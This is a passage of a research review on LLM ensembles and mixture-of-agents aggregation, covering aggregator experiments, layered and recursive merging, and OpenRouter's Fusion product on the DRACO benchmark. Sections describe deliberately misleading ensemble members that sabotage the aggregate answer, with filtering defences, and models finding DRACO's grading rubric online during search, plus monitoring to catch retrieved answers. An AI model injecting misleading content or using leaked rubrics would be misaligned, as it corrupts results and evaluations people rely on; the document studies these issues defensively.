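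### One candidate, repeated

*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, October 2026) tests a newer aggregator, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The main comparison uses 200 questions from FRAMES, a set of factual questions that require several pieces of information. Luna saw only the candidates' final answers, in a prompt with three slots.

Kim compared four conditions: no candidates, one candidate with the other two slots marked empty, the same candidate in all three slots, and three candidates from different models. The weaker panel was Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a tight limit on output. The stronger panel was Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all set to reason at length.

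| What Luna read | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| No candidates | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One candidate, three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three different candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

This is close to a direct test of whether worse answers help, and here they hurt. Only 126 of the weaker panel's 600 answers (21%) were right, while Luna scored 46.5% on its own. Reading those answers lowered Luna's score by five points, or ten questions. The stronger panel's answers were right 54.5% of the time, and reading them raised Luna's score by 15.5 points, to 62%. That is about the same as the 61.5% that Gemini, one of the panel's members, scored alone in an earlier run with a slightly different setup.

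Whether adding models appears to help depends on the control. With the weaker panel, the system's accuracy with three different candidates was 41.5%, which is 3.7 points lower than with one candidate but 2.7 points higher than with one candidate repeated. Repetition itself lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so the repeated candidate is an easy baseline to beat.

With the stronger panel, repeating a single candidate helped by 3.3 points, and the comparison with a single candidate now showed a larger gain from extra candidates than the comparison with a repeated one. The extra candidates added 6.7 points over a single candidate but only 3.3 over a repeated one. Switching to better models therefore raised the apparent value of having several candidates by 10.3 points when the baseline was a single candidate, but by only 0.7 when it was a repeated one.

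The choice of control can make a panel look worth running when it is not. On MultiHopRAG, another test of multi-step factual questions, pairs of different models beat a repeated answer by 9.3 points. They beat a single answer by only 1.0 point and scored 3.0 points below Luna with no candidates, although neither of those last two differences is statistically clear.

Copies add no information, so an aggregator that weighed only evidence would ignore them. Luna's score changed when answers were repeated, which suggests that it counts how many answers agree. In an exploratory breakdown, repeating a wrong answer from the weaker panel lowered the score by 8.7 points, while repeating a right one raised it by 2.4 points with the weaker panel and 5.8 with the stronger. Counting does not explain everything, since repeating a wrong answer from the stronger panel made almost no difference. Real panels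 also contain near-copies, because different models often make the same mistake.

Kim also set up a task that required joining information from different answers. For 180 FRAMES questions, Kim split the relevant Wikipedia text into three packets, had one model write a candidate answer from each, and showed Luna only those answers. Luna scored 47.2%, compared with 65.6% when it read the text itself and 65.7% when it had both. Short answers leave out most of the information that an aggregator would need to join. On MultiHopRAG, adding the candidates to the full text lowered Luna's accuracy from 91.0% to 80.7%.

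An LLM judge scored any answer that did not match the answer key exactly. In a check of 60 responses, it rejected ten correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the reported accuracies are probably somewhat too low.

### Small aggregators reading better and worse work

So far, counting answers explains most of the gains. Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an aggregator can do more. They trained AggLM, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, to aggregate eight solutions to a mathematics problem, rewarding it when its final answer was right. In two-thirds of the sets of solutions used for training, the most common answer was wrong, so choosing it would usually have earned no reward.

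AggLM learned from the 1.7B model's own solutions, but it also worked on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B:

| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 74.2% | 69.3% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Vote over eight 8B solutions | 81.6% | 78.7% | 44.6% | 56.4% |
| Untrained 1.7B as aggregator | 79.9% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 57.6% |
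| AggLM as aggregator | 82.4% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 60.7% |
| Oracle selector | 85.6% | 83.5% | 61.7% | 65.5% |

An extra attempt at each problem cannot explain these scores, because a model that solves 22.5% of the HMMT 2024 problems alone reached 53.0% after reading a better model's work. Taking the most common answer accounts for nearly all of the gain on AIME, where AggLM beat this vote by about one point. On HMMT it led by 8.4 and 4.3 points, and even the untrained model beat the vote, so the aggregator was probably choosing correct answers that most candidates had not given. AggLM's advantage over voting was also largest when the most common answer had few votes, which is consistent with this explanation.

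Extra training in mathematics does not explain the improvement either. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model to solve the same problems directly, its accuracy when answering alone changed by between −1.1 and +4.7 points, which left it far below AggLM.

The paper also tests the opposite case, where an aggregator reads solutions worse than its own. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-1.7B solves 11.8% of AIME 2024 and 6.3% of HMMT 2024. AggLM read eight of these solutions per problem and scored 30.0% and 17.0%. Its HMMT 2024 score is slightly above the oracle selector's 16.1%, so AggLM must have found some correct answers that no candidate had. This is not an impressive result for synthesis, however, because the untrained model scores 50.9% and 22.5% on the same tests when it reasons without reading any candidates.

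Zhao and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is an imperfect control because they did not test AggLM itself as a solver. But a version trained for both jobs scored 49.1% on AIME 2024 when solving alone, so training to aggregate probably did not destroy the model's ability to solve problems. The 4B experiment suggests a more likely explanation, which is that AggLM reads the candidates instead of fully working through the problem itself. It writes 3,000 to 3,800 tokens when aggregating, about a third of what the model uses to solve a problem from scratch. Reading the candidates is a good substitute for that work only when they are better than the answers the model would produce on its own.

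### The best solver may not be the best aggregator

If an aggregator mainly judges other models' work, its solo score should be a poor guide to how well it aggregates. The 2024 results for six models hinted at this. *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example from tests of six newer models as aggregators on five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 8 points higher than Llama-3.3-70B when each answered alone, but 4 points lower as an aggregator.

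Models that scored well on IFEval, a test of following instructions, tended to be better aggregators. This is plausible because an aggregator has to follow an instruction to merge answers, but six models are too few to establish the pattern.

Tang and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B as the main aggregator for their system, which picks seven of 15 open models for each question, merges several subsets of their answers and returns the merged answer that scores best. Llama alone solved 30.0% of AIME 2024 and 73.0% of MATH-500. The system solved 73.3% and 92.6%, slightly more than the best single model on each test. Much of the gain over Llama alone came from choosing proposers well. When Llama aggregated answers from all 15 models in standard MoA fashion, it scored 53.3% and 87.8%, below the 56.7% and 90.2% from a plain vote.

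Kim also found that the effect of other answers depends on the aggregator. When Luna and Qwen3-32B read identical candidates, the effect on accuracy differed by 12.6 points on FRAMES and 11.0 points on MultiHopRAG. The two models had different sampling and reasoning settings, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

### Right answers from all-wrong candidates

The case for joining depends on questions where every candidate fails. *Compute as Teacher* reports that on about 1% of all questions, or about five problems on MATH-500, synthesis was right when all eight samples were wrong. This figure does not give the aggregator's success rate on the all-wrong questions, which a comparison with a fresh solve would need.

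In one example, the problem is to apply a function of complex numbers 2,002 times. The eight samples contained various arithmetic errors, which the synthesised answer avoided. The aggregator may have joined correct parts of the samples, or made a more careful fresh attempt.

The aggregator in this experiment saw the solutions but not the question. It could still have attempted the problem afresh, though less directly. In a trial, adding the question changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the model could apparently work out the problem from the solutions.

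*Compute as Teacher* tests the "one more sample" explanation by varying the number of candidates. Qwen3-4B scored 80% when it read one candidate, compared with 79% for a single sample, and 85% when it read eight, compared with 81% for a majority vote. The extra candidates clearly helped, but they would also help if the model were only counting answers or picking one, rather than joining several together. The lead over voting is also uncertain, because other tables in the same paper put the synthesis score at 81% and 86%, with a standard error of 2 points, and the two other models tested scored within a point of a majority vote.

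A worked example from Zhao and colleagues raises the same doubt. The problem asks for the area of a region in a plane. All eight candidate answers were wrong, but AggLM gave the correct answer, 510. The paper presents this as combining useful strategies. In the published excerpt of its reasoning, however, the model reaches 510 by its own calculation before it mentions the candidates' answers of 15, 28 and 508. It then considers whether 508 might be right, but keeps 510. At least in this excerpt, the candidates seem more like a distraction than a source of useful steps.

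Joining answers is more likely to help on open-ended tasks. *Compute as Teacher* also used HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians listed the points a good reply should include. Synthesis beat the best selection method with all three models, by 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. A merged reply can earn credit for points spread across several candidates, and keeping the good points from each takes no deep insight. However, some of the gain may come from the prompt, which also asked for a comprehensive reply, because the experiment did not have the model answer from scratch under a similar prompt.

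### Weak models as warning signs

An inaccurate model can be informative if its errors follow a pattern. A forecaster who is too optimistic about every new product is useful to anyone who knows this and adjusts for it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, July 2026), a forecasting study, tested whether a program could exploit such patterns in language models.

Douven asked 15 models to estimate the probability of statements from Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money. The program learned from 160 older questions how to combine the estimates. The test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known after every model's training data ended. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

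A plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241 and beat every individual model. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the combined forecast went down when one of those models rated a statement more likely. The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.08) and moderately related to how independent its errors were (0.48).

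Douven then ran an automated search for simple formulas that imitate a neural network trained on the same task. Over 50 runs, the formulas always included three of the four weakest models, Phi-4 14B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with the four strongest. The simplest useful formula had only two inputs:

```
forecast = logistic( Gemini Pro's probability − Claude Haiku's probability )
```

If Gemini Pro gives a probability of 80% and Haiku gives 60%, the formula's forecast is logistic(0.2), or 55%. The formula scored 0.243 on the test questions, almost as well as the full regression.

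Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the regression barely beat that baseline, and the neural network, at 0.264, did worse. The two-model formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so most of its advantage over the plain average comes from avoiding confident mistakes. Fitting many correlated inputs to only 160 cases also commonly produces negative weights.

The patterns seem to carry some real information. The plain average rated a true statement above a false one half the time, which is chance level. The regression did so 63% of the time and the neural network 66%. With 94 questions, luck alone could produce up to about 62%, so the evidence is weak. The approach also needs a record of each model's past answers, which an aggregator reading MoA's unnamed candidates does not have.

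### The explanations sorted by task

On questions with short, definite answers, the experiments suggest that an aggregator gains by counting how often each candidate answer appears and by picking the right one. Counting accounts for most of the gain when the right answer is common among the candidates, but a vote can then do the same with less computation. Picking matters when the right answer is in the minority, and training improves it. Both work best when the panel is at least as good as the aggregator. The CLadder result is the best evidence that an aggregator can gain from a weaker panel, though the proposers there were not much worse than the aggregator.

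Reading much worse answers lowered accuracy on FRAMES and may do the same on competition mathematics, judging by the AggLM scores. Models that reason at length may lose the most, because reading another model's answer can lead them to review it briefly instead of making a long attempt of their own. The weaker-peer effect would then be less likely in current reasoning models than in the models of 2024, which reasoned less to begin with. The right test would give a large reasoning model full solutions from weaker models and compare the results with a fresh solve, but none of these studies did this.

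Joining is most plausible for advice, research reports and other open-ended writing, where the useful parts of an answer are separate points that a model can collect. AlpacaEval consists largely of such tasks, so a weaker model's draft could have supplied points that a stronger model left out. For hard problems with a single answer, there is no good evidence yet that joining happens often enough to outweigh the harm from wrong candidates. An aggregator can use error patterns in forecasting and similar repeated tasks, where the same models answer many comparable questions and someone scores their answers.

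## Experiments on adding layers and on faulty inputs

A second aggregation layer reads merged answers instead of the original ones, so the models get another chance to catch mistakes and to combine points that different models kept in the first merge. But every merged answer draws on the same candidates, so the answers are more alike and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A detail known to only one proposer also has to survive every merge. If each merge keeps it 70% of the time, a chain of three keeps it about 34% of the time. Running several merges side by side makes the detail more likely to survive, because only one of them has to keep it.

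### Scores by layer in the 2024 study

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH after each layer of their six-model stack. The table shows each model's gains from the first round of merging and from the second.

| Final aggregator | Gain from first merge | Gain from second merge | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 9.8 | 2.6 | 55.2% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 7.0 | 0.6 | 57.6% |
| WizardLM | 3.0 | 0.6 | 58.0% |
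| Mixtral 8x22B | 25.2 | 2.2 | 55.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.8 | −0.6 | 57.8% |
| DBRX | 14.2 | 6.6 | 52.2% |
| Average | 12.0 | 2.0 | 56.1% |

The gain from the first merge was six times the gain from the second, and DBRX, the weakest aggregator, accounted for over half of the second merge's total gain. Llama-3 reached 58.4% after one merge, and no model matched that after two. A third layer would therefore have gained nothing on MATH for a designer who already knew which aggregator was best.

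On AlpacaEval, with Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator, the second merge raised the score by only 3.8 points and more than tripled the price per question. Choosing better proposers raised the score by about as much, since two-layer Self-MoA matched the three-layer score.

### Merging a long series of samples

The number of candidates is also limited, because the aggregator's prompt has to hold them all. Li and colleagues avoided this limit with Self-MoA-Seq, which merges samples a few at a time. The aggregator reads six texts at each step: three copies of the current merged answer and three new samples. If the first step reads six new samples, merging 30 samples takes nine steps.

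The copies bias the aggregator towards the answer it has built so far. This helps if the answer is good, but Kim's tests of GPT-5.6 Luna showed that repeating a weak panel's answers can lower accuracy.

Li and colleagues tried between 6 and 30 samples on MMLU and CRUX, using the best small model for each benchmark. Self-MoA-Seq did about as well as merging all the samples at once, or slightly better, and both methods beat the model alone. Adding samples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so they found no sample count that was best in general.

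### Carrying earlier answers forward

In standard MoA, the third layer never receives the first layer's answers. *RMoA* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) changed this with a residual connection, borrowed from neural networks, which carries a layer's input past the layer.

Their system first reduces each layer's six answers to three. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so a program can measure how similar any two answers are. The program keeps the answer that is least similar, on average, to the rest. It then adds two more, one at a time, each time choosing the answer least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. Another model call compares the three chosen answers with the three from the previous layer and lists the differences. The next layer reads the older answers and this list. The process stops early if the comparison finds nothing new for a set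 number of layers.

Xie and colleagues built each stack, up to six layers deep, from copies of one model with different personas. The scores below are averages over AlpacaEval, MATH, CRUX and the corrected subset of MMLU.

| Model | Alone | Standard MoA | RMoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.3 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 78.3 | 79.6 |

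On MATH, adding layers made standard MoA less accurate with all four models, but made RMoA more accurate. Xie and colleagues suggest that models in the later layers of standard MoA hallucinate and change correct answers. In the 2024 study, however, a second merge helped five of the six aggregators. The results may differ because copies of a single model give later layers less varied answers.

Experiments that removed parts of RMoA only partly support its design. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the list of differences lowered scores by 1.3 points on MATH and 1.6 on CRUX. Removing the selection step lowered them by only 0.3 and 0.6 points but raised the bill for three of the tests from about $122 to $207, so the step's main benefit is lower cost. On MMLU, RMoA beat standard MoA by 9.1 points, and removing any one component reduced that lead by at most 0.2 points. Either the components can substitute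 for one another, or something else, perhaps the personas, explains most of the lead.

### Recursive self-aggregation

The strongest case for depth comes from Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. Their method, RSA, uses one model and repeatedly merges small random subsets of a larger pool of answers:

```
start:   sample N independent answers
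repeat:  draw N random subsets of K answers from the pool
         merge each subset into one new answer
         replace the pool with the N new answers
finish:  after T steps, return one answer from the pool at random
```

In the main experiments, N was 16, K was 4 and T was 10, for a total of 160 model calls. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In self-revision, the model revised a single answer over ten steps.

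| Test | One sample | Self-revision | One merge of four | Vote over 160 | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 56.5% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6% | 51.4% | 51.9% | n/a | 56.7% |
| Reasoning games | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 43.5% | 45.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

RSA scored almost 17 points higher than a single merge on AIME, but it used 160 calls and the single merge used five, so the gap is larger than the benefit of depth alone. A majority vote over 160 samples is a fairer comparison. RSA scored higher than the vote by about 5 points on AIME and 12.5 on HMMT, but 0.8 points lower on SuperGPQA, which is multiple-choice. AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each, though the scores are averages over four runs.

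RSA also works with a stronger model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3%. This beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning system, and cost about a tenth as much.

RSA seems to work mainly by spreading correct answers that are already in the pool. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked the share of problems for which the pool contained at least one correct answer, which is the score an oracle selector would get. On the mathematics tests, this share stayed roughly level while the accuracy of a typical answer rose towards it. If merging had often solved problems that no candidate had solved, the share should have risen. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell by 6–8%, so merging eliminated some correct programs.

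With these settings, each answer appears in four of the 16 subsets on average. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, also with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, aggregation was right 67% of the time when one of four candidates was right. At that rate, one right answer would lead to about 2.7 right answers on average after one step, with about a 5% chance of leading to none. A single merge that included the right answer would lose it 33% of the time. These rough estimates assume that the merges succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic for one model working on one problem.

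Merging two answers instead of revising one brought the largest improvement, and merging more than three added little in most tests. A larger pool of answers raises the best result the system can reach, but good answers need more steps to spread through it. Too many steps can also reduce accuracy, which fell after five steps on a set of pattern-recognition tasks.

Training a model to solve problems alone can make it worse at RSA. After Venkatraman and colleagues trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, RSA scored lower than it had with the original model on four of five tests. Training that included merging raised the score on four of the five.

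### One misleading member

Repeated merging can also spread a bad answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested this in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* by making some members of an ensemble deliberately misleading. The ensemble had two layers of three models and a final aggregator, usually Llama-3.1-70B.

On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest ensemble. Making Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the second layer, misleading lowered the score to 37.9%, which cancelled the gain. The score fell by between 4.5 and 7 points when the misleading member was a smaller model.

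The largest drop came on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator, Mixtral, saw only the other members' arguments, and each of those members had a different part of the passage. One misleading member cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that Mixtral scored without the passage or any help.

That was the worst case Wolf and colleagues found. When each member had the whole passage, one misleading member lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8% with Llama-3.1-70B as aggregator, and from 98.2% to 71.8% with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy without a misleading member was so high partly because they told the honest members the right answer and asked them to argue for it.

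Extra layers did not correct the errors. With three misleading members in the first layer and three honest ones in the second, the final answer was right only 23.2% of the time, even though the honest members had the right answer. With the order reversed, accuracy was 64.2%. Wolf and colleagues explain that misleading members did less harm in the second layer because they had received honest answers first. When the misleading members ignored those answers, they did more harm in the second layer than in the first.

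The best defences removed answers that differed from the majority. One of them, Cluster & Filter, sorts the last layer's answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group before the final merge. It raised QuALITY accuracy from 44% to 82% and the AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 50.2%. Another defence runs the aggregator on different subsets of the answers, groups the results in the same way and merges the larger group. It reached 80% and 50.1% but needs many more model calls. Telling the aggregator which group each answer belonged to, without discarding any, raised QuALITY accuracy only to 55%.

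Newer models may be better at spotting a bad source. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model made a series of decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the model could notice contradictions. As that rate rose, Anthropic's Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on route choices, while its Sonnet models fell to 62%. An aggregator in MoA has no such series of reports to learn from.

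### Facts that only one member has

Cluster & Filter discards the answer least similar to the others, whereas RMoA deliberately keeps it. Similarity alone doesn't show whether that answer is wrong or contains an insight the others missed, so Cluster & Filter will discard some useful answers and RMoA will keep some wrong ones.

Aggregators often lose information that only one agent supplies, even without a filter. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 900 tasks in software and data engineering. In one example, a configuration manager passes on the name of a verified software image, and a security auditor names a different one. A third agent merges their work into a complete deployment file but leaves out the verified image. The file looks correct, so a check of the final output alone would miss the problem.

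To measure such losses, Mazumder and colleagues gave one agent a unique identifier and checked how far it travelled through the team. On average, it covered between 62.6% of the full path with Llama-3.1-8B and 94.0% with Qwen3.5-35B. The arrangement of the agents explained between 7% and 40% of the variance. Losses were concentrated where several branches met, because the merging agent tended to drop constraints that only one branch carried. Simple chains have no merging points, but in MoA every model after the first layer merges several inputs.

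These comparisons are imperfect because Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular arrangement. They compared tasks from the same domain and of similar complexity, but some of the effect may still come from differences between the tasks.

*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that blending several models' answers also lost good ideas, keeping only about a quarter of those that had come from a single model.

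Merging does not always lose such contributions. In an example from Venkatraman and colleagues, the task is to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Only one of four candidate solutions ruled out even numbers, and the merged solution used this step to shorten the search. The step may have survived because the aggregator could check it. When a candidate contains an identifier or a private fact, the aggregator cannot check it and can only rely on the source.

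### When agents discuss instead

The hidden-profile task is a standard psychological test of whether a group can use facts that only some members know. The facts that everyone shares favour the wrong option, while facts held by one or a few members show that another option is better. *Consilience* (2026) traces the design to Stasser and Titus in 1985 and cites a 2012 meta-analysis of human studies, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than unshared ones and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

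Anthropic ran this test on its own models. Four copies of a model discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 discussions. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' difficulty was in pooling the facts rather than in reasoning from them.

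Anthropic found that more capable models did better. *HiddenBench* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models from four families on 65 such tasks and also found widespread failures. According to *Consilience*, however, neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted which models did well on it. Mythos 5 is much newer than those models, and Anthropic does not explain why it scored so much higher.

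These results do not transfer directly to MoA, where every proposer normally has the same information. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that when agents hold different clues, asking one of them repeatedly cannot combine the clues. A mixed panel has a milder version of this problem when only one model can supply a fact.

Open discussion also works differently from layers. In a discussion, an agent can ask a question, defend its fact against objections or correct a misunderstanding, but it can also give in to an early consensus. In MoA, the first-layer models answer without seeing one another's work, so they cannot conform. But information moves only forward, so a proposer that mentions a fact cannot raise it again if the next layer leaves it out.

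Kim's FRAMES experiment is the closest test of one-way pooling. In it, Luna did much worse when given answers written from separate parts of the source text than when given the text itself. Wolf and colleagues' honest ensemble did well with a divided passage, but its members already had the right answer, so its score is not evidence that they pooled the facts.

### When another layer is worth its cost

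Token use and waiting time grow quickly with depth. With a 100-token question and 500-token answers, RSA's 160 calls would produce 80,000 output tokens and process about 304,000 input tokens, more than twelve times as many of each as the standard three-layer MoA. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait about a minute and a half for the first word, even with each step's calls running in parallel. A vote over 160 samples produces the same amount of output but processes only 16,000 input tokens and takes one step. This makes it the natural first choice for questions with short answers that a program can match.

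An extra layer is most likely to help when the pool often contains a right answer that the current aggregator misses. HMMT is a good example, since RSA beat the vote there by a wide margin. Once the current score is close to the oracle selector's, picking among the candidates again can add little and may discard right answers. When every candidate is wrong, drawing more samples or solving the problem from scratch is usually a better use of the compute.

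If the problem is that different members have different facts, one model should read all the source material directly, provided it fits in the prompt. If it doesn't fit, the final aggregator should at least receive the original answers along with the merged ones, so that a detail dropped in a middle layer can still reach the user.

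## Multi-model products in use

Several companies and open-source projects began offering layered ensembles as products in 2026. Their reports cover things that most controlled experiments leave out, such as current models with web access, long research tasks, waiting times and costs. But the reports rarely include the controls needed to explain a gain, and a company testing its own product has a reason to publish favourable results.

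### How Fusion works

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single interface. It launched Fusion in June 2026. Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, the company's announcement, describes how it works. A panel of models answers the question in parallel, and each model can search the web and open pages. An analyst model (OpenRouter calls it the judge, although it gives no scores) reads all the answers. It lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, which points only some cover, which insights come from only one, and what they all leave out. The model the customer called then writes the final answer from this analysis.

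According to OpenRouter's documentation page *Fusion*, a panel can have up to eight members, and each can search for up to eight rounds by default. The calling model also acts as the analyst unless the customer chooses another. The calling model receives the panel's full answers along with the analysis, so a detail that the analysis omits can still reach the final answer. Panel members cannot start their own Fusion calls, which limits the system to one round of Fusion.

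In standard MoA, the aggregator compares and merges the candidates in one step, while Fusion compares them before merging them. Fusion's web tools are a bigger change. Like MoA proposers, Fusion panel members reason differently about the same question, but they may also have read different pages, so their answers can contain different facts.

### The DRACO scores

OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity. *DRACO* (2026) explains that the tasks derive from real requests to Perplexity's research product. Each task has a rubric of about 39 weighted criteria, roughly half of which assess factual accuracy. Some criteria have negative weights, so an answer loses points for errors such as dangerous medical advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded every answer three times.

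| Panel | Final answer by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 69.0% (93 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 twice | Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
| None | Fable 5 | 65.3% (93 tasks) |
| None | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3% |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 60.0% |
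| None | Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| None | Kimi K2.6 | 53.7% |
| None | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.4% |
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% |

OpenRouter's main claim is that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 together beat Fable 5 alone by 3.7 points. The results for Opus are more informative because they include a panel of two copies of the same model. Opus scored 58.8% alone, 65.5% when paired with itself and 67.6% when paired with GPT-5.5. Pairing Opus with itself therefore produced about three quarters of the 8.8-point gain that came from pairing it with GPT-5.5. OpenRouter did not pair Fable 5 with itself, so its results don't show how much of the 3.7-point gain came from GPT-5.5.

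Thomas suggests that the self-pairing gain comes largely from the synthesis step. Some of it may come from extra searching, since the pair could read about twice as many pages if each copy of Opus had the same search allowance as the solo run. Thomas also suspects that Opus alone would have scored higher with a larger allowance. The results do not include a solo run with double the allowance, which would have tested this.

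Small differences in the table could be due to chance, and OpenRouter gives no margins of error. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on the same 100 tasks, and its 95% intervals for differences of less than ten points were plus or minus one to two points. By that standard, the 6.7-point gain from self-pairing is probably real, the further 2.1 points from GPT-5.5 are borderline, and the 0.7 points from adding Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance.

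An earlier version of the announcement, dated 29 May, supports this reading of the Gemini result. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), adding Gemini to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the overall score from 66.0% to 65.9%. Scores rose by 2.4 points on academic questions and fell by 2.7 on general knowledge, but those categories have only 12 and 9 tasks.

### Three cheaper models

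The panel of three cheaper models scored 64.7%, higher than any of its members or Opus alone. But Opus wrote the final answer, so the result also tests how much Opus gains from other models' work. It gained 5.9 points, slightly less than it gained from two of its own answers.

The panel members averaged 52.4% alone, about six points below Opus, although DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus. By contrast, Kim found that GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on short factual questions after reading a weaker panel's answers. The type of task may explain the difference. Research reports suit merging better than short factual answers do, and they can also draw on all three models' searches.

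In the May version, the same three models ran without Opus, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the final answer. The panel scored 63.8%, almost 22 points above its best member and 3.4 above GPT-5.5. Two of the models' solo scores changed greatly within weeks, so the gain over the best member is not strong evidence for combining cheap models.

| Model alone | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 60.0% |
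| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.0% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.6% | 60.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.3% | 53.7% |

Thomas does not explain the jumps. The models could run code in June but not in May, though this made little difference to the other three models. If a fault in the May set-up lowered the solo scores of DeepSeek and Kimi, most of the 22-point gain may be an artefact. The panel beats DeepSeek's June score by only 3.5 points.

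Thomas says the cheap panel, with Opus as writer, costs half as much as Fable 5 and scores nearly the same. The comparison is useful to customers, but it doesn't show that a panel is the best use of the money. OpenRouter did not compare a panel with a single model given the same budget, such as several DeepSeek answers merged by DeepSeek.

### Missing tasks, leaked rubrics and different judges

Fable 5's content filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks, and OpenRouter left them out of both Fable scores. Those two scores can still be compared fairly if both cover the same 93 tasks, but comparisons with the other rows are less reliable. For example, the Opus and GPT-5.5 panel scored 67.6% on all 100 tasks. If it averaged 90% on the seven missing tasks, it scored 65.9% on the other 93. If it averaged 40% on the seven, it scored 69.7% on the other 93, above the Fable panel's 69.0%. The table therefore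 doesn't show which of the two panels is better.

A more serious problem was that the models found DRACO's grading rubric online when OpenRouter first gave them web search. According to Thomas, they found it with ordinary search terms and were not trying to cheat. OpenRouter blocked the sites hosting it before producing any of the published scores.

A blocklist works only for copies that somebody has found. Any copy it misses would probably raise the scores of panels more than those of single models, because a panel runs more searches and what one member finds can end up in the final answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a second safeguard, used for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. A model reads every transcript for signs that the tested model retrieved answers from a site about the test, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong.

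The same document reports a DRACO score of 80.4% for Opus 4.8 alone, almost 22 points above OpenRouter's figure. Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort with a limit of a million tokens and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. The DRACO paper found that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank, so the judge alone could explain the gap, though Opus's larger budget may also contribute. Anthropic's score therefore does not show that Opus alone beats OpenRouter's best panel, which scored 69.0%.

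### An independent test with newer models

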